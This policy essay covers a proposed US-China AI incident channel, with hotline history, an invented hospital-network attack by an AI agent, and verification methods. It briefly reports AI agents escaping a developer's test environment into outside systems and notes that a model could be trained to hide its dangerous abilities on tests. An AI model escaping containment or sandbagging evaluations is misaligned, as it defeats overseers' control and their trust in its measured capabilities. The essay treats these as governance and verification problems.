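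Military AI is another gap. The September summit also produced an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) raises the case of an American drone losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The warning might go through the AI channel, a military line or both, and two offices could easily send different versions.

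### Lessons from the Cold War

During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of the most important letters from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador later recalled, in a passage quoted by Ruhl, that Soviet diplomats in Washington gave their telegrams to a messenger and could only pray that he would not stop on the way. The delays persuaded both governments to set up a direct link, according to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore.

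Faster delivery would not have solved every problem. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) describes President Kennedy and his advisers guessing at Moscow's intentions from Khrushchev's contradictory letters. The same difficulty could arise over an AI channel if a ministry and a technical agency from one government both wrote to the other side.

The Washington-Moscow hotline opened in August 1963. It used teleprinters so that leaders and their advisers could read a written message carefully before they answered. Each side wrote in its own language. Operators exchanged test messages every hour so that they would notice a fault before anyone needed the line.

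The Washington-Moscow hotline had its first major use in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and the U.S. Navy sent aircraft toward it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate. His message is a good model for an AI alert because it described and explained something Soviet forces could see for themselves, and asked for no concession.

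In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Because the agreement covered unexplained incidents, a government could give a warning before it knew the cause. Ruhl proposes a similar agreement for AI, which might also require notice of major training runs. Such notice would reveal much more about a country's progress than a warning about an accident, so it would be harder to obtain.

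The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 let American and Soviet naval officers discuss near misses without involving their countries' leaders. The two navies' ships had been shadowing each other dangerously closely, and some had collided. The navies agreed on signals for ships to use, banned mock attacks on each other's ships, and exchanged information about collisions through naval attachés. Their officers also met to review incidents nearly every year, and kept doing so after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

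Ruhl notes that a U.S. commission on AI suggested a version of the 1972 agreement for autonomous systems, and that Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, saw the agreement as a model for managing U.S.-China competition. The precedent fits military drones better than software agents, because a captain can usually see which navy's ship has come too close, while an agent in a hospital network has no marking to show which country it came from.

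### The U.S.-China record

The United States and China have several hotlines, but Beijing has rarely used them in a crisis. The two countries established a presidential link in 1998 and a defense link in 2008, added video to the defense link in 2015, and later set up lines for cybercrime and for space.

After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused for several days to take President Clinton's call, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed with its crew on the Chinese island of Hainan. President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang, according to a former official cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*.

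Accounts of the EP-3 case differ on how the lines performed. Freeman and McFarland report that the Chinese Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador, while Pacific Forum (2022) reports that Beijing answered no calls for 24 hours. Pacific Forum also believes that nobody used the presidential link, whereas Karson and Koh report that calls on it went unanswered. In either case, the link did not connect the leaders when they needed it.

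The defense link is slower than the word "hotline" suggests. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) explains that one government requests a call between senior officials and the other has at least 48 hours to respond, though they can agree to talk sooner. Kristen Gunness, then a Pentagon adviser, recalled that the phone rang unanswered in March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship. The two militaries spoke about 24 hours later.

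David Sedney, who negotiated the U.S.-China defense hotline for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings. He said that when Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to check with their leaders, and nothing happened. His account weakens the case for keeping a channel ready through routine use, because regular tests can show that the equipment works and staff will answer, but not that anyone will have permission to talk in a crisis.

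Beijing cut contacts more widely after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. It cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other fields, including climate, counternarcotics and transnational crime. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the top U.S. military officer, could not reach their Chinese counterparts during the visit, according to Freeman and McFarland.

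This episode complicates two proposals for an AI channel. Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to run it because military contacts may be especially vulnerable to political shocks. They accept that no channel is immune, but most of the contacts Beijing stopped in this case were civilian. Godek and Elmgren take the maritime consultations between the two militaries as their model of a durable dialogue, yet Beijing cancelled those too. The consultations resumed in 2024, so a channel built on this model may be more likely to recover after a crisis than to work during one.

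In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to Defense Minister Wei Fenghe within hours, but Wei declined. China's Defense Ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Washington had just called off Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing, so both governments were withholding contact to show displeasure.

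The main success came in the autumn of 2020, when American officials learned that China's military feared an attack before the U.S. presidential election, and Milley used the defense link to reassure his counterpart. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial contacts, which had passed on China's fear.

### Why Beijing may choose not to answer

American officials see a hotline as a way to keep a crisis from getting worse by correcting misunderstandings before someone acts on them, and they expect urgent replies to urgent messages. Freeman and McFarland argue that Chinese leaders see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders", which encourage American forces to take risks near China by making those risks seem safer. Fortune describes a related suspicion among Chinese leaders that Washington calls to avoid the consequences of its own provocation.

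Silence can also be useful to China. According to Freeman and McFarland, Chinese strategists have written about crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and a quick call might waste that chance. Chinese officials would also rather discuss what they consider the root cause of a crisis, usually American conduct toward China, than the procedure for handling it.

The structure of the Chinese government is a further obstacle. Junior officials could be accused of coming under foreign influence if they spoke freely to foreigners, so they wait for the top leadership to consult and decide, which can take days. Even a duty officer in Beijing who wants to help may not answer during that time.

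These explanations differ in what they predict for an AI incident. If Beijing stays silent mainly to punish the United States or gain leverage, it may answer when Chinese hospitals are failing and it needs to know how to protect them. The 2020 case supports this, because China welcomed a call that gave it information it badly wanted. In the cases where communication failed, China either blamed the United States or, as in 2009, was applying the pressure itself, and no attacker was harming both countries. But if the main obstacle is fear among junior officials, even a message that plainly helps China could wait for hours.

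Xi has recently spoken more favorably of contact. Karson and Koh note that after the May summit he urged both sides to make good use of their diplomatic and military channels. In Shenzhen he called for closer communication to guard against AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Such statements could give a duty officer some political protection, though Beijing has often welcomed hotline talks after one crisis and then ignored the hotlines in the next.

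Freeman and McFarland therefore want Washington to support channels that are less likely to be suspended. They also relay Ruhl's idea of a text line that would let a junior official acknowledge a message without replying to it. This is probably the most useful change the two governments could make, because the official wouldn't have to give an opinion. Not publicizing the line would also help, since a channel that two presidents announced at a summit is an obvious one to suspend when either wants to show anger.

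### An AI agent in both countries' hospitals

The following invented case assumes that the channel has all the parts described above. It begins at 3 p.m. on a winter Saturday in Washington, which is 4 a.m. on Sunday in Beijing. Hospitals in Ohio lose access to patient records, and two water companies switch to manual control. Hospitals in Jiangsu province have the same trouble. Investigators in each country suspect ordinary criminals, and neither government knows about the other's victims, so neither has reason to send an alert yet.

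By the second hour, an American security company has captured part of the intruding AI agent. The agent is built on a Chinese open-weight model and gets in through a flaw in a program technicians use to maintain equipment remotely. Investigators in Beijing have traced its commands to rented servers in Virginia. Each government now has a fact that seems to implicate the other, though neither is strong evidence.

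In the third hour, the company finds Chinese hospitals on the agent's list of targets, and reports from the program's maker confirm that some have failed. Both countries are suffering damage and neither knows who is responsible, which meets the condition for contact. The American duty officer names the maintenance program on the standard form, lists the traces the agent leaves, and advises operators to disconnect the program from the internet until its maker fixes it. This protects hospitals without revealing the flaw to anyone who might exploit it.

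The officer can attach the list of Chinese targets because a private company found it. If the list had come from an intelligence agency's access to Chinese networks, even writing "your hospitals are affected" could expose that access. The officer would then write only that organizations in other countries may be at risk. The form does not mention the Chinese model because Beijing could take the mention as an accusation, and hospitals can protect themselves without knowing about the model.

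The exchange could fail at this stage if officials in Washington hold back the notice while they argue about naming a suspect. It could also fail in Beijing, where it is now about 7 a.m. on Sunday. The Chinese officer should confirm within two hours that a specialist has read the message, since an automatic receipt would show only that it had arrived. If no one answers, the Americans send the notice through the embassy and ask the program's maker to warn its Chinese customers directly, which it can do even if neither government is willing to talk.

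Around the sixth hour, Beijing can in return send the addresses of the servers in Virginia and a request to take them offline. Any victim's records would show the addresses, so sharing them reveals no Chinese intelligence source. Washington can then ask the hosting company to disconnect the servers. The company should keep a copy of their contents, because Chinese officials might otherwise suspect the Americans of destroying evidence.

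Beijing may also ask whether an American agency is running the agent. If the officer says no, Beijing cannot tell from the answer alone whether it is true. And if Washington always denied involvement when it was innocent, its silence in another incident would look like an admission. The officer is better off declining all such questions, under a rule that both sides know in advance.

By the ninth hour, the story is public. An American senator has blamed China because of the model, and Chinese commentators have blamed the United States because of the servers. If either government quotes the private notices for political advantage, the other will probably stop sending them. A short statement, agreed in advance, could confirm that the two sides are exchanging technical information to protect hospitals, without discussing who is responsible.

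The specialists hold a call in the twelfth hour, with interpreters who have the glossary. The Americans explain which repair worked, and the Chinese report that the agent returned after hospitals restarted their computers because it had hidden a copy in a backup system. Sharing these facts saves each side several hours. Neither delegation discusses how its intelligence agencies are hunting for the attacker. If someone raises chips or Taiwan, the chair ends that discussion and returns to the repair.

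At the end of the first day, most hospitals are working again and nobody knows who launched the agent. The duty officers set a time for the next message. If either government had found good evidence that the other was responsible, it would have ended the technical exchange and raised the matter elsewhere. Karson and Koh would also keep attribution, and attacks clearly traced to a state, out of the channel. Under the defense link's timetable, China would still have another day to respond to the first request for a call.

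Kimmel's survey of seven former U.S. officials who had taken part in talks with China gives some independent support for starting with software flaws. The officials rated 12 possible subjects for an AI dialogue and gave only two a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk and using new models to close security holes in open-source software. Seven people are a very small sample, but they had years of experience with such talks failing.

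### Alerts that look like deception or guilt

A government that receives an alert may suspect a trick. NIPP, an American defense policy institute, argues (2026) that Beijing wants international AI agreements partly because it expects the United States to obey them while the Communist Party makes sure that Chinese organizations do not. An incident channel could become similarly one-sided, with Washington reporting its failures while Beijing collects the reports and hides its own failures.

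An alert system is less vulnerable to cheating than an arms control treaty because it doesn't limit anyone's weapons or models. A country could learn about its rival's accidents without ever sending alerts itself, but the rival would eventually notice and could share less. False alerts are a greater danger. An attacker could invent a threat to persuade hospitals to disconnect a program they need, or to see how their defenders react. The recipient should therefore look for the reported traces on its own networks and try the suggested repair on a few machines first, which it can do without believing what the sender says about its motives.

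An alert may also raise suspicion, because a guilty government might send one to appear innocent. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20 percent chance that Washington is behind an attack, and that a guilty government would be twice as likely as an innocent one to send an early warning. A warning from Washington should then raise their estimate to 33 percent. If both governments always sent an alert once an incident met the threshold, the estimate would stay at 20 percent, because a guilty government would be no more likely than an innocent one to send it. This is an argument against the purely voluntary system that Karson and Koh recommend. The two governments could promise to send an alert for every qualifying incident without attaching legal penalties.

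The fear of admitting guilt is harder to remove. Under Bessent's description, each country would report incidents involving its own models, so nearly every alert would amount to an admission of responsibility. The developer's lawyers would worry about lawsuits, and officials about blame. The form could state that a notice is not an admission of fault, and the threshold for reporting could depend on the harm done, regardless of who built the model. An American official could then report an attack on hospitals without first deciding whose model was responsible.

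Such wording would protect a government only from the other government. It would not bind a court, a newspaper or a member of Congress, and in China it would not protect a local official whose superiors wanted someone to punish. A government whose own model had clearly caused the damage would still be tempted to wait. The best reason to send the alert anyway is that the victims will probably find out where the damage came from. A country that had sent them a repair in the first few hours would be in a better position than one that had said nothing.

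## Preparation inside governments and through unofficial dialogues

In the hospital case, the American duty officer could send a warning in the third hour because others had decided months earlier what the officer was allowed to send. Two presidents who want to cooperate cannot easily make that decision on the day of an emergency. No agency in either capital has all the technical knowledge, security and trade powers, and diplomatic standing needed to make it alone.

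### Why willing leaders may still be unable to act

Asia Society calls this problem the "expertise-authority gap". The officials who know most about testing frontier models usually lack the power to act on the results, and the agencies with that power have little ability to test models. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) uses the same phrase for the gap between governments, which have the authority to manage a national crisis, and the companies, universities and safety researchers that have most of the knowledge. Reorganizing agencies could narrow the gap inside a government, but officials would still depend on what engineers at OpenAI or DeepSeek chose to tell them.

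An example with invented numbers shows how much delay this can cause. Suppose eight American offices must approve the notice about the hospital agent, and each has a 90 percent chance of doing so within two hours. If they decide independently, the chance that all eight will finish in time is only 43 percent, even though none objects. If only two offices had to approve, the chance would be 81 percent.

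Asia Society thinks the 2024 Geneva dialogue ended with the change of administration mainly because generalists from the White House and the State Department ran it, rather than institutions with technical skill and authority over frontier models. It does not claim that bureaucracy matters more than distrust. Its explanation is plausible but hard to prove, since a new president might have dropped a well-staffed dialogue just as quickly.

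Drug enforcement is a useful comparison. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that American and Chinese agencies had recently solved several drug cases together and caught dozens of suspects in the two countries. A drug agency has both the experts and the power to investigate, so each side knows whom to call. Capable agencies can produce results when political relations allow cooperation, but they can't prevent a suspension like Beijing's in 2022, which covered counternarcotics and other fields.

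### Who does what in Washington and Beijing

Asia Society divides the work into five functions. The table adapts its account to late 2026.

| Function | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); Energy Department laboratories | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes |
| Judging security threats | National Security Agency; cyber agencies | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; the military |
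| Weighing effects on industry | Commerce; Treasury | Industry and science ministries; the state planning commission |
| Dealing with the other government | Treasury; State | He Lifeng's trade team; Foreign Ministry |
| Deciding | The president, with National Security Council staff | Xi and the party leadership |

The Treasury leads the AI dialogue for the United States because the dialogue grew out of trade talks that Bessent was already running. Hass and Chan reported that his team had also prepared Trump's May trip to Beijing. The president listens to Bessent, which would help greatly in an emergency, but the Treasury has little experience with AI, and Asia Society expects his small staff to struggle to coordinate the other agencies.

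Most of the government's testing expertise is in CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models, but the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop a release. CAISI is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. If experience at a leading laboratory can get someone removed, CAISI will find it hard to recruit people who understand the newest models. In June, officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing evaluations while the government carried out the new executive order on AI.

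The June order created a classified process for testing whether a model has dangerous cyber abilities, and encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The security agencies lead that work with CAISI's help. The National Security Agency is an obvious source of cyber expertise, but Asia Society doubts that it should take part in the early talks because it is also an intelligence service. The Energy Department is a less obvious candidate, but its nuclear security arm has tested Anthropic's models in secret since April 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

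The State Department has the embassy in Beijing and an arms-control bureau that already deals with escalation. The National Security Council staff would normally settle disagreements among these departments, but the Trump administration cut that staff sharply in 2025.

Companies have the logs, the engineers and often the only people who can shut a system down. They can also help across borders without official involvement. Xiao reports that defenders used an open-source model made by Z.ai, a company on the U.S. Entity List, to help contain the OpenAI agent that had entered Hugging Face in July.

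In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry represents China on AI governance but lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct other ministries. It relies on outside experts, especially at Tsinghua University. The Cyberspace Administration has more power at home, because developers must register generative AI services with it and submit security assessments. It also polices online opinion, and its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. The industry ministry sets technical standards, the science ministry funds research, and the state planning commission has growing influence over chips and data centers.

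CAISI has no obvious Chinese agency to deal with. Its nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), unveiled in February 2025. Asia Society stresses that CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself, though several members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the Entity List, which complicates its participation in official talks.

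The pairing of the two governments' political leads may also not suit an emergency. Bessent's counterpart, He Lifeng, handles finance and trade, but a warning about hospital networks would concern the Cyberspace Administration, which answers to a different part of the party leadership. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above the Cyberspace Administration, and Asia Society expects AI threat assessments to reach the top quickly by that route. An alert sent to He's office would first have to cross from one chain of command to the other. To avoid this, Bessent and He could run the scheduled dialogue while the duty officers work in, or directly with, CAISI and the Cyberspace Administration.

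### China's emergency and safety frameworks

China has put more of its domestic emergency system in writing than many Americans assume. The national emergency plan that the party and the State Council issued in February 2025 covers AI security, among other risks. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI, according to Xiao.

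The main technical document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's cybersecurity standards committee and its national cyber emergency center first issued in September 2024, under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. Version 2.0, issued a year later, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it introduces a system for grading risks. Asia Society considers it the closest thing China has to an official classification of frontier risks. American officials drafting incident categories could start from its grades, so that they would be asking Beijing to accept terms Chinese officials already use. However, the framework is guidance and gives no agency the power to halt a model.

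In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published a risk-management framework for developers. It sets "red lines" for dangers that a developer must not accept and "yellow lines" that give earlier warning. Yellow lines could trigger technical talks, provided developers measure how close their models are to them.

China's rules on reporting cyber incidents are stricter than its guidance on AI. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report a fairly serious incident within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. Officials in Beijing might therefore learn of failing hospitals in Jiangsu sooner than officials in Washington learned of failing hospitals in Ohio. But these reports come from victims, who would not know that an AI agent was responsible. The rules also don't cover whether Beijing should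 inform anyone else.

### What to prepare and how to keep it current

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 Center for a New American Security paper by Egan, Michaels and Withers, urges Washington to write contingency plans for AI emergencies so that it can change policy quickly. It proposes a working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the National Security Council and the White House science office. This group could be responsible for most of the documents and routines that a plan for contacting Beijing requires.

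The most important document is a short decision memo that specifies who may authorize contact. The working group would draft it, the departments would record their objections in advance, and the president would sign it. It should list posts rather than individuals, because the people will change, with at least two deputies for each post. A duty officer might have standing permission to send a technical notice, a cabinet secretary might approve a call between specialists, and only the president might approve joint action. The memo should expire after a year so that someone has to renew it, and every new cabinet member involved should review it within a month of taking office.

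Beijing needs an equivalent even more, because a junior official there takes a greater personal risk by answering a foreigner. Xiao suggests starting modestly by designating AI emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a formal crisis mechanism. This would not require a new agency. According to Xinhua, the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to map out an action plan for the whole relationship, and negotiators could include in it a list of contact points and a date for exchanging the list.

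The next step is to prepare a file of draft texts: the technical notice, a reply to a Chinese notice, an invitation to talks, a joint press line and a message ending the exchange. Lawyers, intelligence officers and a translator should clear each one before an emergency. The working group should review the file whenever a new generation of models appears, since a form written for chatbots may have no place to describe a thousand agents acting together.

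Part of a bilingual glossary already exists. The American and Chinese experts on the Brookings and Tsinghua teams each wrote a glossary of AI terms so that each side could see precisely what the other meant, according to Brookings. This works better for rivals than negotiating a single definition of each term, because officials can use the glossaries while they still disagree. Someone in each government should adopt the terms officially, add new ones twice a year, and mark the pairs that look equivalent but aren't, perhaps starting with "Super Intelligence."

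Technical staff with security clearances take the longest to prepare. An engineer may wait many months for a clearance, and would also need training in what not to reveal to a foreign official. Because staff leave, the government would have to keep clearing and training replacements. If it trained 12 specialists and a third of those remaining left each year, only about five would be left after two years. The government could keep a reserve of cleared people at companies and national laboratories, with written agreements that release them from their normal work in an emergency.

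None of these people can act until a company reports an incident to them. The June order relies on voluntary cooperation, but Egan and colleagues expect voluntary reporting to become less reliable as developers have more to lose from being open. They want the government to prepare mandatory reporting and testing in case the voluntary approach fails. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. At the rate assumed earlier, the number of infected hospitals would grow 64-fold in 24 hours. The law also directs routine reports to a state emergency office, which has no reason to know about a channel to Beijing. A federal duty could cover far fewer incidents but require faster reports. For example, a developer could have one hour to telephone a designated office once it knows that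 its system is acting on other people's networks, and could send the written report later.

Consulting allies before warning Beijing is courteous but slow. Allied intelligence services share secrets on condition that the recipient does not pass them on without permission. If a British agency had found the Chinese hospitals on the agent's target list, Washington would have needed London's consent before warning Beijing. Allies may also be the victims, as Australia was in June, and they would be angry to learn of an attack on their own systems from Chinese officials. Washington can resolve this by consulting allies about the plan in advance and only notifying them during an emergency. It could show a few close allies the notice form now, get their consent to release certain technical facts, and agree that they will receive any alert at the same time as Beijing.

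Allies have their own reasons to help. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for AI that automates AI research, and that the United States pursue similar guidelines in its dialogue with China. If the institutes agreed on test methods first, American specialists would bring the Chinese a text already tested among allies, and those allies would have less reason to fear a private bargain between the two powers. But consulting allies could end up giving them a veto, or a skeptical ally could leak the plan.

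Exercises are the only way to test whether any of this works before a real incident. Egan and colleagues recommend regular exercises that include officials, companies and nonprofit groups, as well as a review after every real incident. A useful exercise for the hospital case would begin without warning on a Saturday and measure the time between a company's first call and a notice ready to send. If that takes nine hours, the organizers can see which office caused the delay and change the memo. A larger annual exercise should include cabinet members, since they are most likely to insist on rewriting the text.

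### What unofficial dialogues contribute

American officials can rehearse their own decisions, as in RAND's exercises, but they can only guess at China's. Unofficial dialogues can reduce this guesswork because they include Chinese experts, who can explain which words would cause offense or which ministry would ignore a message.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has gone furthest on military AI. It had held 14 rounds by June 2026 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson distinguishes governance, which makes a crisis less likely, from preparedness, which limits the harm once one has begun. Sisson divides a crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. The other side sees only the action and its effects, so it has to guess whether a technical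 failure or a government's decision started the crisis.

Sisson also compares three ways to choose which dangers to address. Officials could multiply each danger's probability by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. They could list the scenarios they can foresee, but that would leave out the ones they can't. Or they could begin with the systems closest to military use. In a reply, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua prefers to start with those mature systems while watching for newer ones that arrive suddenly. Sun's approach is also a sensible way to choose exercises.

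Colin Kahl, an American participant and former Pentagon policy chief, turns Sisson's scheme into a list of measures that officials could use. The list includes a joint classification of failures and incidents, standard procedures for communicating when a military AI system does something unintended, and agreed ways to verify text and voice messages. Kahl also wants each government to promise not to use AI to imitate the other's official communications. Sun adds error logs and joint crisis simulations, but warns that even the best technical scheme will fail without political trust.

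The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists, including Chinese and Western winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In a 2024 statement from Beijing, which Lawfare quotes, participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". At a meeting in Venice later that year, they called for international agreements on emergency preparedness. These scientists can show that experts from both countries consider a danger real, which is a good basis for a trigger. They are less suited to settling practical details, such as who should answer an emergency call.

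Smaller visits can test a particular idea. In April 2026 Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing with Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren 2026) describes their presentations on loss of control of AI at two forums, followed by private meetings with researchers, officials and company representatives. Beall drew on Western and Confucian thought to argue for restraint, Elmgren explained layered monitoring of AI systems, and Kelly presented a method from intelligence work for spotting warning signs before a crisis. They came home convinced that there was a basis for structured talks.

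Track 1.5 meetings add officials who can listen, try out a proposal and deny that it was official. The August 2026 meeting in Beijing could have done this, but its broad agenda left little time for incident forms. A narrower meeting might bring together the two duty offices and the outside experts who wrote the glossaries. Xiao notes that direct contact between researchers has become harder. He wants protected meetings, online or in third countries, that people can attend without fear of trouble with a future visa or employer.

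### Whether unofficial talks reach policy

The evidence that unofficial dialogues influence government decisions is suggestive at best. In May 2024, DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported that experts with close government ties were meeting in Thailand around the time of the official talks in Geneva. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have said they will support both governments. But these ties don't show that participants influenced decisions, and the official dialogue stalled that year anyway.

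The strongest sign that unofficial dialogues influence governments is on the Chinese side, where the same people appear in both settings. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who signed statements at the international dialogues, also backed CnAISDA. Xue Lan, another of its backers, leads the Tsinghua institute that the Foreign Ministry relies on and chairs a national committee on AI governance. Such people can bring ideas from a conference into a ministry. Their careers don't prove that the dialogues changed policy, though, because the Chinese government might have reached the same views on loss of control from its own research.

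Unofficial dialogues are less closely connected to government on the American side. Asia Society finds that U.S. officials, including those from CAISI, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community by mid-2026. Kelly and colleagues had all worked in or near government, and the presidents agreed to AI talks less than three weeks after their trip. But Treasury officials were already preparing to put AI on the agenda, so the trip probably helped prepare for the talks more than it changed anyone's mind.

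The best example in the wider record of unofficial dialogue is still General Milley's 2020 call to his Chinese counterpart, which unofficial contacts helped to prompt. The contacts passed one urgent fact to someone who could act on it, which is easier than persuading a government to adopt a policy. This suggests that a practical test for any Track 2 dialogue is whether each delegation knows the name of an official who will take its call.

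### The Nunn-Lugar program of 1991

In late 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart with roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. After the failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August, Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat, visited Moscow and came back worried about who controlled the weapons. Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed spending up to $1 billion of the defense budget on aid to the Soviets, but they withdrew the proposal in mid-November because Congress did not want to help an old enemy.

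Researchers at Harvard, led by Ashton Carter, had meanwhile studied what could happen to the weapons if the Soviet state broke up. On 19 November Carter briefed Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican. The two senators then presented their colleagues with a narrower proposal, limited mainly to securing and destroying weapons. The Senate approved it by 86 votes to 8 within a week of the briefing, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. The law allowed the Pentagon to use up to $400 million.

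The August coup created a political opening, but the first proposal failed. The second succeeded partly because preparation allowed the researchers to describe the danger precisely and the senators to offer a limited response. Over the following years, the program helped remove all nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

Congress acted much faster than the Pentagon could carry out the program. The Pentagon had to find the money in its existing budget and negotiate legal agreements with each new country. It signed one with Russia in June 1992, but not with Ukraine until October 1993. The analysts had prepared the argument and a policy, but no one had worked out the contracts, liability terms and inspection rights. For an AI plan, the equivalent mistake would be to have a persuasive paper and a willing president but no license, cleared staff or Chinese office ready to receive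 the notice.

The comparison with American help in dismantling Soviet nuclear weapons fails in several respects. Moscow was desperate for money and wanted help, whereas Beijing is a confident rival that would probably treat an American offer as an insult or a trick. The Soviet collapse also reduced the fear that help would strengthen an enemy, while making a Chinese model safer could make it a better competitor. Nuclear weapons were physical objects held by a state, and Americans could watch workers cut up a missile, but private companies own most advanced AI models, and anyone can copy an openly released one.

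Even under those favorable conditions, the cooperation did not last. Russia let the original agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining joint work on nuclear security the following year, as relations collapsed over Ukraine. But the warheads had already been removed from three countries, and they stayed out after the cooperation ended. American and Chinese officials should likewise give priority to help whose benefits would outlast cooperation, such as repairing a hospital's software.

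## Checking what the other side says

In the hospital case, Chinese officials could act on the American notice without believing it, because they could look for the agent's traces on their own networks. Most other statements would be harder to check, such as a foreign laboratory's account of an accident, or a claim that a new model passed a safety test or that a large training run has stopped.

A contingency plan should include work on verification tools before the two presidents are ready to sign an agreement, because the tools take much longer to build than a political opportunity is likely to last. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, estimate that engineers could design, build and install monitoring devices outside AI chips in perhaps several months, while new features inside the chips would take several years. They think that with serious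 effort, governments could verify compliance with rules on computing in data centers within a few years.

Waiting also makes the task harder. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that AI chips are spreading to more places and that better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to the most advanced AI development. But the steps Barnett recommends now, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them, would not commit any government to a halt.

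### Whether an incident happened as described

Suppose Beijing had wanted to check OpenAI's account of its agents' escape in July 2026. Investigators could have started with the victims, which included Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The victims' records would have shown what the agents did on their systems, but not what had happened earlier inside OpenAI's test environment.

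Only the developer's logs could show that, and the developer could edit them before handing them over. A cryptographic commitment makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash, a short string computed from a file that changes if anyone alters a single character. The developer could deposit a hash of its logs with a neutral body every day. After an incident, it would release the relevant log, and investigators would compute the hash again. If the two hashes matched, nobody had changed the log since the deposit. The log could still have been incomplete or false from the start, but a developer can hardly prepare a false record of an accident it did not expect.

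In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would record a hash of all the data entering and leaving a data center. An inspector could later demand the original data behind any hash. If an AI agent had escaped, that data could show which outside systems it had contacted and when. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

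Questioning people requires less equipment. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the United States open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and let Chinese officials ask questions. An invented story is harder to maintain under questioning by specialists than in a written statement. A government's own intelligence might confirm or contradict the account, but challenging a detail may reveal how the government knows.

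None of this helps much if a developer says nothing about an incident that harmed nobody outside the company. An employee might report it, or an intelligence agency might happen to find out. A plan should therefore treat the absence of reports as very weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

### Whether a model passed a stated test

The two sides could begin with a shared testing protocol that each runs on its own models. It would fix the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and how testers score the answers. Neither side would need access to the other's models, so specialists could start within weeks of agreeing on the text. The protocol would show each side how the other tests, but not whether the reported scores are true.

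A laboratory could invent a test score, or test many versions of a model and report only the most convenient result. It could also train the model on the questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. On tests of dangerous abilities, a developer might prefer a low score, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knew the questions could train a model to hide what it can do. Testers therefore want to keep their questions from developers, who also want to keep their models secret.

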